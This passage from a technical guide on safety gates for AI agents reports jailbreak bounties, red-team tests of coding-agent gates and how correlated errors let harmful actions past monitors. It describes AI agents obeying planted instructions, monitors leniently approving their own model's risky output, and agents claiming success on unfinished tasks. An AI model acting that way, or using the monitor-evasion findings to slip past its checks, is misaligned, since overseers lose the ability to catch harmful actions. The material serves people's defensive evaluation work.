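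The demonstration was easier to attack than a real service in two ways. Participants could see from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. In normal use, the company could investigate people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fix weaknesses once it knew about them.

The bounty also exposed faults outside the classifiers. One report appeared to succeed because the software kept sending up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after a classifier flagged the answer. Most of the best-scoring reports exploited the grader more than the safeguards. A developer should therefore attack the whole gate as installed and have people inspect the apparent successes.

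*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. The main change is that the classifier reads each answer together with the question, because some harmful answers look harmless alone. The table counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that got the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

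| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| The same, in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final system also needs only 3.5% of the computing that the previous generation needed. Its refusal rate was measured on real traffic in December 2025, so this time the low refusal rate and the adaptive testing apply to the same system. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak. Its lower rate of vulnerabilities is less certain, because at the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding no more than one.

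The result also depends on who is attacking the system. No bounty hunter found an attack that made the two-stage system answer every question at the required level of detail. Expert attackers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Measuring the effort

Skilled attackers succeed so often that evaluators have begun to measure how much effort they need. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards in partnership with the companies that build them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. An expert needed ten minutes to break one system's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours to break those of a system released six months later.

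That progress is uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, so a developer should check which category a published figure covers. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that Davies's team had taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

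Expert hours may become a poor measure as attackers automate. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to break. AISI found almost no relation between a model's score on a science test and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 is a perfect relation), and attributes most of the difference in resistance to how much work developers put into safeguards. But Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers resisted more attacks than smaller ones trained on the same data. Upgrading a predictor may well help, but the developer still has to test the new one.

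FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, built a toolkit that combines known jailbreaking techniques. It then estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost below $300 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The toolkit found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. An expert who learned from each attempt could probably find one for less.

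Whether finding a weakness is worth $14,000 to an attacker depends on how often they can reuse it. It may not be worth that much to reach one company's files, but if it works against 10,000 users of the same coding agent, the cost is $1.40 per user. The time a vendor takes to notice and repair a weakness therefore matters as much as the cost of finding it.

### Apollo's retest of auto mode

Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions guarded by Claude Code's auto mode. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested the strengthened classifier on attacks that Anthropic never received. Anthropic reports that on this held-out set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets combined, its miss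 rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The held-out set is the important part of the design, because a classifier can learn to recognise particular attacks without getting better at anything else. If that set also started at 12%, the figures work out as follows for 1,000 attacks:

120 earlier misses − 60 now caught + 18 newly missed = 78 misses

Nearly a quarter of the remaining misses would then be attacks that the earlier version had stopped. An attacker can retry failed attacks after every update, so a developer should test each update against old attacks as well as new ones.

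Some of this change may be chance. A classifier whose verdicts vary from run to run will catch some of its earlier misses on a second attempt without having improved. It will also miss some attacks it caught before, and the two effects tend to cancel in the total. The fall from 12% to 7% is therefore better evidence of improvement than the recovery of half the misses, although Anthropic does not report how many attacks these percentages are based on.

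Anthropic also does not report how the changes affected false blocks, so the classifier may have missed fewer attacks because it became stricter. That is less likely because the repair mostly added context, but measuring false blocks on ordinary work would have settled the question.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises the question of when the gate should step in. It can block a risky change when the agent writes it, or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Blocking early stops some work that would never have done harm, but waiting leaves fewer chances to catch the attack. A miss rate can hide this question, because two testers who disagree about it could count the same session differently, one as a catch and the other as a miss.

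### The Trajectory Labs comparison

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode and Codex against planted instructions, using 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not received. None of the 720 attacks on auto mode succeeded. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of private data.

| Agent | Attack success without the gate | Attack success with the gate |
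|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% for each |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

In the right-hand column, auto mode and Auto-review were tested with different agents, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to the gates alone. Without a gate, the Claude models carried out the planted instructions in an average of 0.09% of attempts, or about two of 2,160 (720 per model), so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The test is good evidence that the whole product resisted these attacks, but very weak evidence about its harm predictor.

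The Trajectory Labs test is more informative about Auto-review. Successful attacks fell from 137 to 42 in 720 attempts, so Auto-review stopped roughly 70% of the attacks that would have worked. In OpenAI's own tests on synthetic injections, the reviewer missed far fewer, between 0.7% and 9.8%. Those tests presented the dangerous action to the reviewer, whereas Trajectory Labs counted any successful attack, including those whose actions may never have reached the reviewer. The agents also used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions.

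The attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, so this was not an adaptive test of either gate. Using that model could have favoured OpenAI, if attacks tuned on one Claude model transfer best to another, or Anthropic, if the company had since trained its newer models to resist attacks that worked on the old one.

Within weeks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had built an attack for this target, described in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026). He says it works 80% of the time. In a few cases the gate even blocked the agent's attempt to stop the harmful code. The 80% success rate is compatible with no successes in 720 attempts, because those attempts used a fixed collection of attacks.

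The published tests can be compared on the points that decide how much a robustness claim is worth:

| Test | Adapted to the tested version? | What attackers could use | Effort | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 classifier bounty | Yes | The design and feedback on answers | Over 3,000 hours | About 44% |
| 2025 public demonstration | Yes | Immediate grades | About 3,700 hours | Not reported |
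| 2026 production classifiers | Yes | Much as in the 2025 bounty | 1,736 hours | 0.05% |
| Apollo's retest | No, held-out attacks | Not reported | Two-week pilot | Not reported |
| Trajectory Labs | No, held-out attacks | An older Claude model | 72 scenarios, ten runs each | Not reported |

Someone choosing a gate for a coding agent should ask the vendor for the test in the third row. In that test, people attack the current version for a stated number of hours, and the vendor reports the result along with the same version's false-block rate. Anthropic has published such results for its chatbot classifiers but not for auto mode.

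### Retraining, randomisation and certified robustness

Retraining on known attacks protects against those attacks and may protect against similar ones. Apollo's held-out set shows roughly how well a repair can generalise, although that repair was not mainly retraining. Nasr and colleagues also broke three defences that had been trained on adversarial examples. Retraining doesn't guarantee protection against a new kind of attack, so it is useful mainly because it is fast and each repair forces the attacker to search again.

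Randomisation makes that search harder by varying the predictor. Suppose a gate picks one of four predictors at random for each check, and an attacker has an input that defeats only one of them. Each attempt then has a 25% chance of success, but the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 94%. Randomisation therefore helps only if a few refusals end the session or alert somebody. It gives no protection against an input that defeats all four predictors.

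Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the verdict. One method shows the predictor many random samples of the words in an input and takes a majority vote. If the input has n words, each sample keeps k of them, and the attacker may replace r words, the chance that a sample contains a replaced word is:

Δ = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. Replacing r words can change the predictor's verdict on at most a share Δ of the samples, so if it classifies more than a share 0.5 + Δ of them as dangerous, the replacement cannot change the majority vote.

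For a 100-word request, with samples of 10 words and three words replaced, Δ is 0.27, and the proof works if the predictor classifies more than 77% of the samples as dangerous. With ten words replaced, Δ is 0.67 and the required share rises to 117%, which is impossible, so the verdict can't be certified. The proof is even further from covering an attacker who rewrites the whole request. Even when the proof works, the original verdict may be wrong, because the proof only shows that the replacements don't change it.

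A predictor can be wrong because its verdict stays the same when an agent's command changes slightly. In the artefact-cleanup task, the user is allowed to delete obj-dev-auth-4812-ckpt but not obj-dev-billing-4812. If a file name counts as one word in the certificate, the two delete commands differ by one word, and a predictor certified to give both the same verdict must be wrong about one of them.

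## Checking whether the predictor shares the agent's mistakes

A harmful action can get past a predictor with no attacker involved if the agent and the predictor make the same mistake. In the artefact-cleanup task, an agent might mistake obj-dev-billing-4812 for one of the user's stale files and propose deleting it. A predictor that misreads the request in the same way will allow the deletion.

The miss rate that matters in use is therefore conditional on the agent:

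miss rate in use = P(predictor allows the action | the action is harmful and this agent proposed it)

A test on curated examples measures how often the predictor misses harmful actions chosen by a tester, rather than those the agent proposes. Testers often choose actions that are plainly wrong. A well-meaning agent proposes harmful actions mostly when it misjudges them as acceptable, and a similar model may make the same mistake. Anthropic's classifier missed a larger share of real overeager actions than of synthetic attacks, which fits this explanation, though the kinds of harm also differed.

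### How overlap changes the miss rate

Suppose a developer prepares 1,000 tasks, each with one tempting harmful action. The agent proposes that action in 100 of them, so its error rate p₁ is 10%. The predictor would allow it in 50, so its error rate p₂ is 5%. How many harmful actions get through depends on how many tasks fall into both groups. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this identity:

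P(both err) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

The term p₁p₂ is the overlap that chance would produce. The rest is the extra overlap from the error correlation ρ, which is zero when the errors are independent. The identity rearranges the definition of correlation. P(both err) cannot exceed the smaller of the two error rates. Dividing P(both err) by p₁ gives the miss rate in use.

| Overlap | Both err, out of 1,000 tasks | Miss rate in use |
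|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 5 (0.5%) | 5% |
| ρ = 0.3 | 25 (2.5%) | 25% |
| Full overlap | 50 (5%) | 50% |

A test that ran the predictor on all 1,000 harmful actions would measure a 5% miss rate in every row. But with 100 dangerous proposals and 90% coverage, about 15, 32 or 55 would be executed, depending on the row. Full overlap gives a ρ of 0.69 here, rather than 1, because the agent errs twice as often as the predictor, so the predictor doesn't share half of the agent's errors. Overlap can also be smaller than chance, which makes ρ negative. A developer who trains a predictor on an agent's past mistakes is aiming for this.

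Two quite different models will make the same error if both lack a fact they need. In most of Yang and colleagues' out-of-scope actions, the missing fact was an unstated rule. Zanolini's *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) found, in a test of payment approvals, that monitors reading the same false record could fail together even when they ran on different models. A developer can reduce these shared errors by supplying the missing rule or an independent record, but shared errors that come from the models themselves are harder to remove.

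### Language models that are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. It measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

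Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

These percentages are not values of ρ. A gate's verdict has only two values, so an agent and a predictor that are both wrong about an action always agree. The relevant measure for a gate is how often both are wrong about the same action, and that depends on more than their choice of wrong answer.

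Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, come closer to measuring this. They compare how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The adjustment is necessary because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on at least 81% of questions. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Similarity still rose with capability. Harder questions explained little of the rise, and the cause is still unknown.

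Each of nine judge models also gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%).

An obvious response is to choose a predictor from a different model family than the agent's. Gorbett and colleagues tested how much that helps, using 15 open models from five families and true-or-false claims from five datasets. They measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept. They took each model's verdict both from its text answer and from probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations.

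With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The drop in false agreement with the first kind was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared only models of similar size.

The identity shows why the benefit is so small. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, they will both accept the same false claim 4% of the time by chance. A correlation of 0.36 adds 5.8 points to this false agreement and one of 0.26 adds 4.2, so at best it falls from 9.8% to 8.2%. Even that reduction would disappear if the model from the other family were slightly less accurate and accepted 26% of false claims instead of 20%.

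Probes reduced false agreement more. With both methods set to accept the same share of claims, the rate was 13.3% for text answers and 9.1% for probes. Nearly all of the gain came from the probes' greater accuracy, which lowered chance overlap from 9.3% to 5.4%. The part due to correlation hardly changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%. The comparison also favoured the probes, because the researchers trained them on labelled claims and gave the text answers no such help.

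False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, a much wider spread than among these averages. Someone choosing a predictor should therefore measure false agreement in the pair they intend to deploy, and not rely on the two models being from different brands. The study used fixed claims that neither model had written, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output.

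### Errors in agents' own work

Code review offers closer evidence. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten current models review code that the same ten models had written as agents. Each model contributed 109 implementations that failed hidden tests, paired with 109 correct implementations of the same requests. The reviewing models were not told which model had written the code.

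None of the ten could reliably tell wrong code from correct code. Seven accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all GPT models, accepted fewer, but they also rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. These three treated their own code quite differently from everyone else's:

| Three GPT reviewers | Own code | Other authors' code |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong code accepted | 68–82% | 37–52% |
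| Correct code rejected | 14–34% | 45–61% |

The reviewers were more lenient towards their own code whether or not it was right. They were about equally bad at telling right from wrong in their own code and other authors' code, so this is closer to a shift in the threshold than to a particular inability to see their own mistakes. A gate with a fixed threshold still has a much higher miss rate when the agent and the predictor are the same model. Claude Opus 5.5 showed a smaller difference, accepting 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other authors'. For four of the ten models, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

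These percentages cover failures on hidden tests, not dangerous actions, so they do not carry over to a gate that blocks deletions. A language model wrote the specifications from tests that the agents never saw, so some shared errors may come from an unclear specification, much as a gate and an agent can both lack the same rule.

A different model is not always a better reviewer of an agent's work. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, a comparison from 2026, two models solved programming problems and revised each other's drafts:

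| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | Same model | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Same model | 3 | 3 |

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude was the stronger writer. Its drafts got worse when GPT-5.5 reviewed them, while GPT-5.5's drafts improved with either reviewer. This result fits the finding from fixed claims that a reviewer's accuracy can matter more than its model family.

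Mistakes left over after an earlier check are especially hard to catch. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) collected 55 agent-written patches that had passed a benchmark's tests but failed stricter ones. Three Claude models reviewed the patches at three effort levels, and every combination accepted at least 45% of them. More effort cut the share that Claude Opus 5.5 accepted from 67% to 45%. For 32 of the patches, however, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests checked. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software has a model review every change.

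The pattern is similar for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *OSReward* (2026) reports that every judge model tested erred most often by accepting a task the agent had not finished. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one. The judges relied far more on the agent's account of what it had done than on the screenshots, so they often passed a failed run that ended with a claim of success. Here the predictor picks up the mistake from the agent's account, which is another reason to use the gates that withhold the agent's prose.

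### Self-attribution bias

A model's verdict on an action can also depend on where the action appears in a conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions in three formats. In the baseline format, the user supplied the action in a new conversation. In the other two, the model rated the action in the same response that contained it, or in answer to a follow-up question. The models often rated the same action safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier output.

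In one experiment, researchers planted fake maintainer comments in software projects, asking for insecure code. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, so the experiment measured how a model judges a mistake it has already made. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was presented as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 when asked in a new conversation, but at 0 when asked in a follow-up question. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

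Telling a model who had written the patch did not produce the bias. Average ratings in the baseline format stayed within about half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model, to another model or to nobody. Larger reasoning budgets did not consistently reduce the bias. The bias was strongest for text the model had actually generated, which suggests that models somehow recognise their own output, but the mechanism is unknown.

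This is also why an ordinary test can miss the problem. The researchers measured the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch would be rated higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. For another model's patches, this probability was 0.99 even in the two self-attributing formats, but for the monitoring model's own patches it fell to 0.92 when the rating came in reply to a follow-up question and 0.89 when it came in the same response as the patch. A developer who tested the monitor on a fixed collection of patches would have seen only the 0.99 and might have set the threshold based on it.

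The remedy is to show the predictor the action in a fresh context. Asking the agent a follow-up question instead is easy to build, and can cost less if the provider reuses computation from the conversation. The coding and browser gates described earlier use a separate reviewer, so this bias should matter less for them. Khullar and colleagues used short exchanges and models from 2025 or earlier, and did not measure the size of the effect in long sessions.

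A fresh context does not remove errors that the agent and the predictor have both learned. Cuadron and Gupta's GPT reviewers still favoured their own code, although nothing in the conversation marked it as theirs. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found little benefit from a new session alone. The model's F1 score was 27.1% in the original session and 28.6% in a new one, a difference that could be chance. The new session also withheld the original request, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of starting a new session. The reviewer was looking for 150 planted errors rather than mistakes it had made itself, so the test could miss a bias that applies mainly to a model's own mistakes.

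### Running an on-policy test

An on-policy test measures the predictor on actions proposed by the agent it will guard. The developer runs the agent in a sandbox on tasks like the real ones and records each proposed action before it takes effect. People then label the actions without seeing the predictor's verdicts. The predictor must receive exactly the input it will receive in deployment, including any summary of a long conversation, with the action in the same place.

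Harmful proposals may be too rare to collect from ordinary tasks. The developer can add ambiguous requests, as Ji and colleagues did, or plant instructions and keep the runs in which the agent obeys. This produces a usable number of mistakes, but only of the kinds these methods can cause. A predictor tested on planted instructions might do much better or worse when the agent misreads an ambiguous request. The developer should therefore report results separately for each source, and also for any real mistakes they can find.

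Every harmful proposal also needs an acceptable counterpart, such as the same delete command aimed at a file the user is allowed to delete. A small judge model in *trajectory-judge* (2026) caught 99% of the faults in 400 agent sessions, but only by flagging 397 of the sessions, including every one without a fault.

To find out whether a curated test is misleading, the developer can fill in a paired error table. Each task needs a known harmful action, which the tester puts to the predictor whether or not the agent proposes it. For the invented 1,000 tasks with a correlation of about 0.3, the table looks like this:

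| | Predictor allows | Predictor blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes the harmful action | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Agent avoids it | 25 | 875 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The predictor misses 25% of the harmful actions that the agent proposes and under 3% of those that the agent avoids, so the overall miss rate of 5% is not accurate for either group. With 25 misses in 100 harmful proposals, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 34%, so even a test this small would rule out a true miss rate of 5% for proposed actions. A developer with little time can fill in only the top row of the table, which gives the miss rate in use but doesn't explain it.

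To compare two candidate predictors, the developer should give both the same proposals and count the cases where only one errs. Suppose the first predictor alone misses 13 harmful actions and the second alone misses 3. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time (McNemar's test). Harmful actions that both miss don't affect the comparison, but the developer should examine them most closely, because switching predictors would not catch them.

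Contradictions can reveal some errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model a claim and its opposite separately, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two." If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true one. The contradictions show that the models agree on a false claim in at least 6% of pairs, but without labels the other 4 shared errors look the same as correct answers.

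A developer could adapt this to a gate by asking a critic model, in separate contexts, whether the user permitted a deletion and whether the user did not. If the critic answered "yes" to both, one answer would have to be wrong. The study did not test this on agents, and a critic that never contradicted itself could still be wrong.

People can use the predictor's confidence to help choose which allowed actions to audit. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that two probes had both accepted and ranked them by the lower of the two probes' confidence scores. In the least confident tenth, 23% of the claims were false, compared with 10% overall. Auditing the least confident decisions therefore finds more errors than a random audit of the same size, but the audit still needs to include some randomly chosen actions to catch errors made with high confidence.

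The developer has to repeat the on-policy test whenever the agent or the predictor changes, because the result applies only to the pair tested. Suppose a new predictor lowers p₂ from 5% to 4% but resembles the agent more, so that ρ rises from 0.3 to 0.45. It scores better on the full set of harmful actions, but its miss rate in use rises from 25% to 30%. Goel and colleagues found that models become more similar as they become more capable, which makes such a result plausible, though they did not test gates.

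Improving the agent can also raise the predictor's miss rate without letting more harmful actions through. If a new version of the agent makes 50 mistakes per 1,000 tasks instead of 100, but keeps the 25 that the predictor also makes, the miss rate doubles from 25% to 50%, while the number of harmful actions that get through stays at 25. After an update, the developer should therefore compare that number as well as the miss rate.

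## Deciding whether more predictors lower the risk

When a predictor misses too many dangerous actions, adding another may help. To find out, a developer needs to count how many dangerous actions and how many acceptable ones the new predictor blocks among those the existing predictor allows. The new predictor's overall miss rate does not show whether it will help. If it misses 5% of dangerous actions, and those include everything the existing predictor misses, it adds no protection.

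The gate discussed earlier has a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-block rate, so it allows 17 of the 100 dangerous actions in a million. Suppose a new predictor has the same error rates, and its misses and false blocks each have a correlation of 0.39 with the existing predictor's. If either predictor can block an action, the joint-error identity implies that the new one catches 8.6 of the 17 misses and blocks about 2,400 more acceptable actions. Adding it is therefore worthwhile when one harm is worse than about 280 false blocks.

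If the errors were independent, the new predictor would catch 14 of the 17 misses and block about 4,000 more acceptable actions, which is also about 280 false blocks per prevented harm. Correlation therefore reduces the number of harms the new predictor prevents without raising the number of false blocks per prevented harm, as long as the two predictors' false blocks overlap as much as their misses do. If their misses overlap but they block different acceptable actions, the number of false blocks per prevented harm rises.

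The developer should also compare the second predictor's extra false blocks per prevented miss with those from making the existing predictor stricter. For Claude Code's classifier, using only the first stage adds about 7,800 false blocks per prevented miss, as calculated earlier. A second predictor would add far fewer at 280, though that figure comes from an invented example and 7,800 from measured rates.

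The benefit of a new predictor is hard to measure because it depends only on how many of the existing predictor's misses the new one catches. If a new predictor caught five of the nine actions that Anthropic's classifier missed, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate on such misses would run from about 27% to 81%.

The same test applies when the existing safeguard is the model itself. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that much of the overlap between what monitors catch and what models refuse arises because both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. The paper recommends measuring a monitor's recall on harmful requests that the model would have answered. For a gate, the equivalent is the share of dangerous actions it catches among those that would otherwise have run.

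### Joint failures in redundant software

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write separate programs to the same specification, and the programs vote on each output. The method's expected reliability depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran a million tests on each version. Six versions never failed, and the others all passed more than 99% of the tests.

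Given the individual failure rates, two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 tests if their failures had been independent, but they failed together on 1,255. On two of those tests, eight versions failed. About half of the faults involved more than one version. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. Versions from one university also shared faults with versions from the other.

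The experiment covered one small program, mostly written by people with little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded that redundancy may still improve reliability, but by less than a calculation based on independence predicts.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programmers who never communicate can still produce programs that fail together. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose programs would fail on input x. For two programs chosen at random:

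P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The failures are independent only if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally hard. Suppose programs fail 10% of the time on average. If they fail 2% of the time on half the inputs and 18% on the other half, two programs fail together 1.64% of the time, instead of the 1% expected from independent failures. If every program fails on the same tenth of the inputs and never on the rest, two programs fail together 10% of the time, so the second doesn't lower the risk.

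Voting can even make failure more likely on hard inputs. If each program has a 60% chance of failing on an input, a majority of three fails 65% of the time and a majority of nine fails 73%.

Safety engineers often summarise shared failures with a single number, the common-cause fraction β. This is the share of each channel's failures that come from a cause affecting every channel at once. For two channels that each fail with probability p:

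P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p = 10% and β = 0.1, the result is 1% + 0.81%, or about 1.8%, compared with 1% for two independent channels. A third channel lowers it to about 1.1%, but adding more channels can't bring it below βp, which is 1% here. After the second channel, finding and removing shared causes is therefore more useful than adding channels.

A fixed β is less suitable for a gate under attack, because when an attacker keeps reusing an input that defeats both predictors, almost all the failures have a common cause.

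### Nine judges with about two effective votes

Language models also fail on the same inputs often enough to undermine a vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the one that 100 people chose most often.

The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

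effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding any number of judges with the same average correlation would bring this to at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. In a simulation, independent judges with the same error patterns reached about 94%. On three other datasets, including one that compares chatbot answers, the best judge was more accurate than the panel. Finding that judge requires labelled examples, but any serious test of a gate requires them too. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456.

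All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. On 29 of the 51, they all chose the same wrong answer, so 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong. A developer who skips further checks on an action because every predictor approves it may be taking a much larger risk than the predictors' individual error rates suggest.

Some of these errors may be reasonable interpretations of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity doesn't explain everything, because the number of effective votes rose only to 2.7 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed.

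The effective number of votes describes a panel that decides by majority, not a gate in which one predictor can block an action. In Kohli's data, at least one judge was right on 949 of the 1,000 pairs, compared with 718 for the best judge alone, but at least one was wrong on 710. If the same error patterns applied to a gate, letting any judge block would cut misses from the best judge's 28% to 5% but would also block 71% of acceptable actions.

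### Choosing a combination rule

Suppose a gate has three predictors, each with a 10% miss rate and a 2% false-block rate. The table compares independent errors with errors correlated at 0.391, Kohli's figure. The correlated results assume that the difficulty of actions follows a beta distribution, as in the earlier example of repeated attempts.

| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, correlated | False blocks, independent | False blocks, correlated |
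|---|---|---|---|---|
| One predictor | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Any may block | 0.1% | 2.7% | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Majority vote | 2.8% | 8.1% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Cascade that rechecks only blocks | 27.1% | 19.2% | Under 0.001% | 0.5% |

When errors are correlated, "any may block" misses 27 times as many dangerous actions as it would if errors were independent, but still only about a quarter as many as one predictor. A majority vote is barely better than a single predictor. The cascade in the last row works like Claude Code's two stages, and produces more misses but fewer false blocks.

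Another kind of cascade uses a cheap model first and sends only its uncertain verdicts to a more expensive one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this design on essays, chatbot replies and other work that people had already graded. One of the cheap models was Jev, which returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers. The researchers compared 84 of Jev's most confident errors with the verdicts of three language models. A language model repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of these cases, whereas the rate would have been about 50% if the models' errors had been independent.

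The best cascade was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge when the second model came from a lower-priced range, even though the researchers chose the threshold with hindsight. Pooling the models' verdicts did no better. Cascades did match the best language model for less than half its cost in most tests. In a gate that uses a cascade, a harmful action that the cheap model confidently judges safe never reaches the expensive one. If the two models share confident errors, as these did, sending the action on would often not help either.

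The "any may block" rule has another weakness, because anyone who can mislead one predictor into blocking can stop legitimate work. Zanolini's payment test measured this with twelve monitors, made by pairing each of four small models with each of three records: the invoice, the company's own vendor record and the supplier's website. Some attacks tried to get a fraudulent payment approved, and others to get a correct one blocked.

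The rules approved almost no fraud but differed greatly in how many correct payments they blocked. Requiring approval from monitors that read at least two different records blocked 0.9%. The best voting rule, which gave more weight to accurate monitors, blocked 7.4%, and a simple majority vote blocked 57%. In an earlier round, requiring all twelve monitors to approve had blocked 98.5%. These percentages would be much lower in ordinary traffic, because most of the correct payments here came with text meant to get them blocked.

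Counting records did not resolve every case. One planted note misled ten of the twelve monitors into blocking, and the two that still approved had read the invoice. The gate could not distinguish this case from a fraud in which a forged invoice had fooled the same two monitors. The advantage of counting records also depends on how easily text can mislead the models. Three large commercial models ignored nearly all the planted notes, and for the two with reported results, any rule that required approvals based on two of the three records worked perfectly.

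### Seven safeguards around one chatbot

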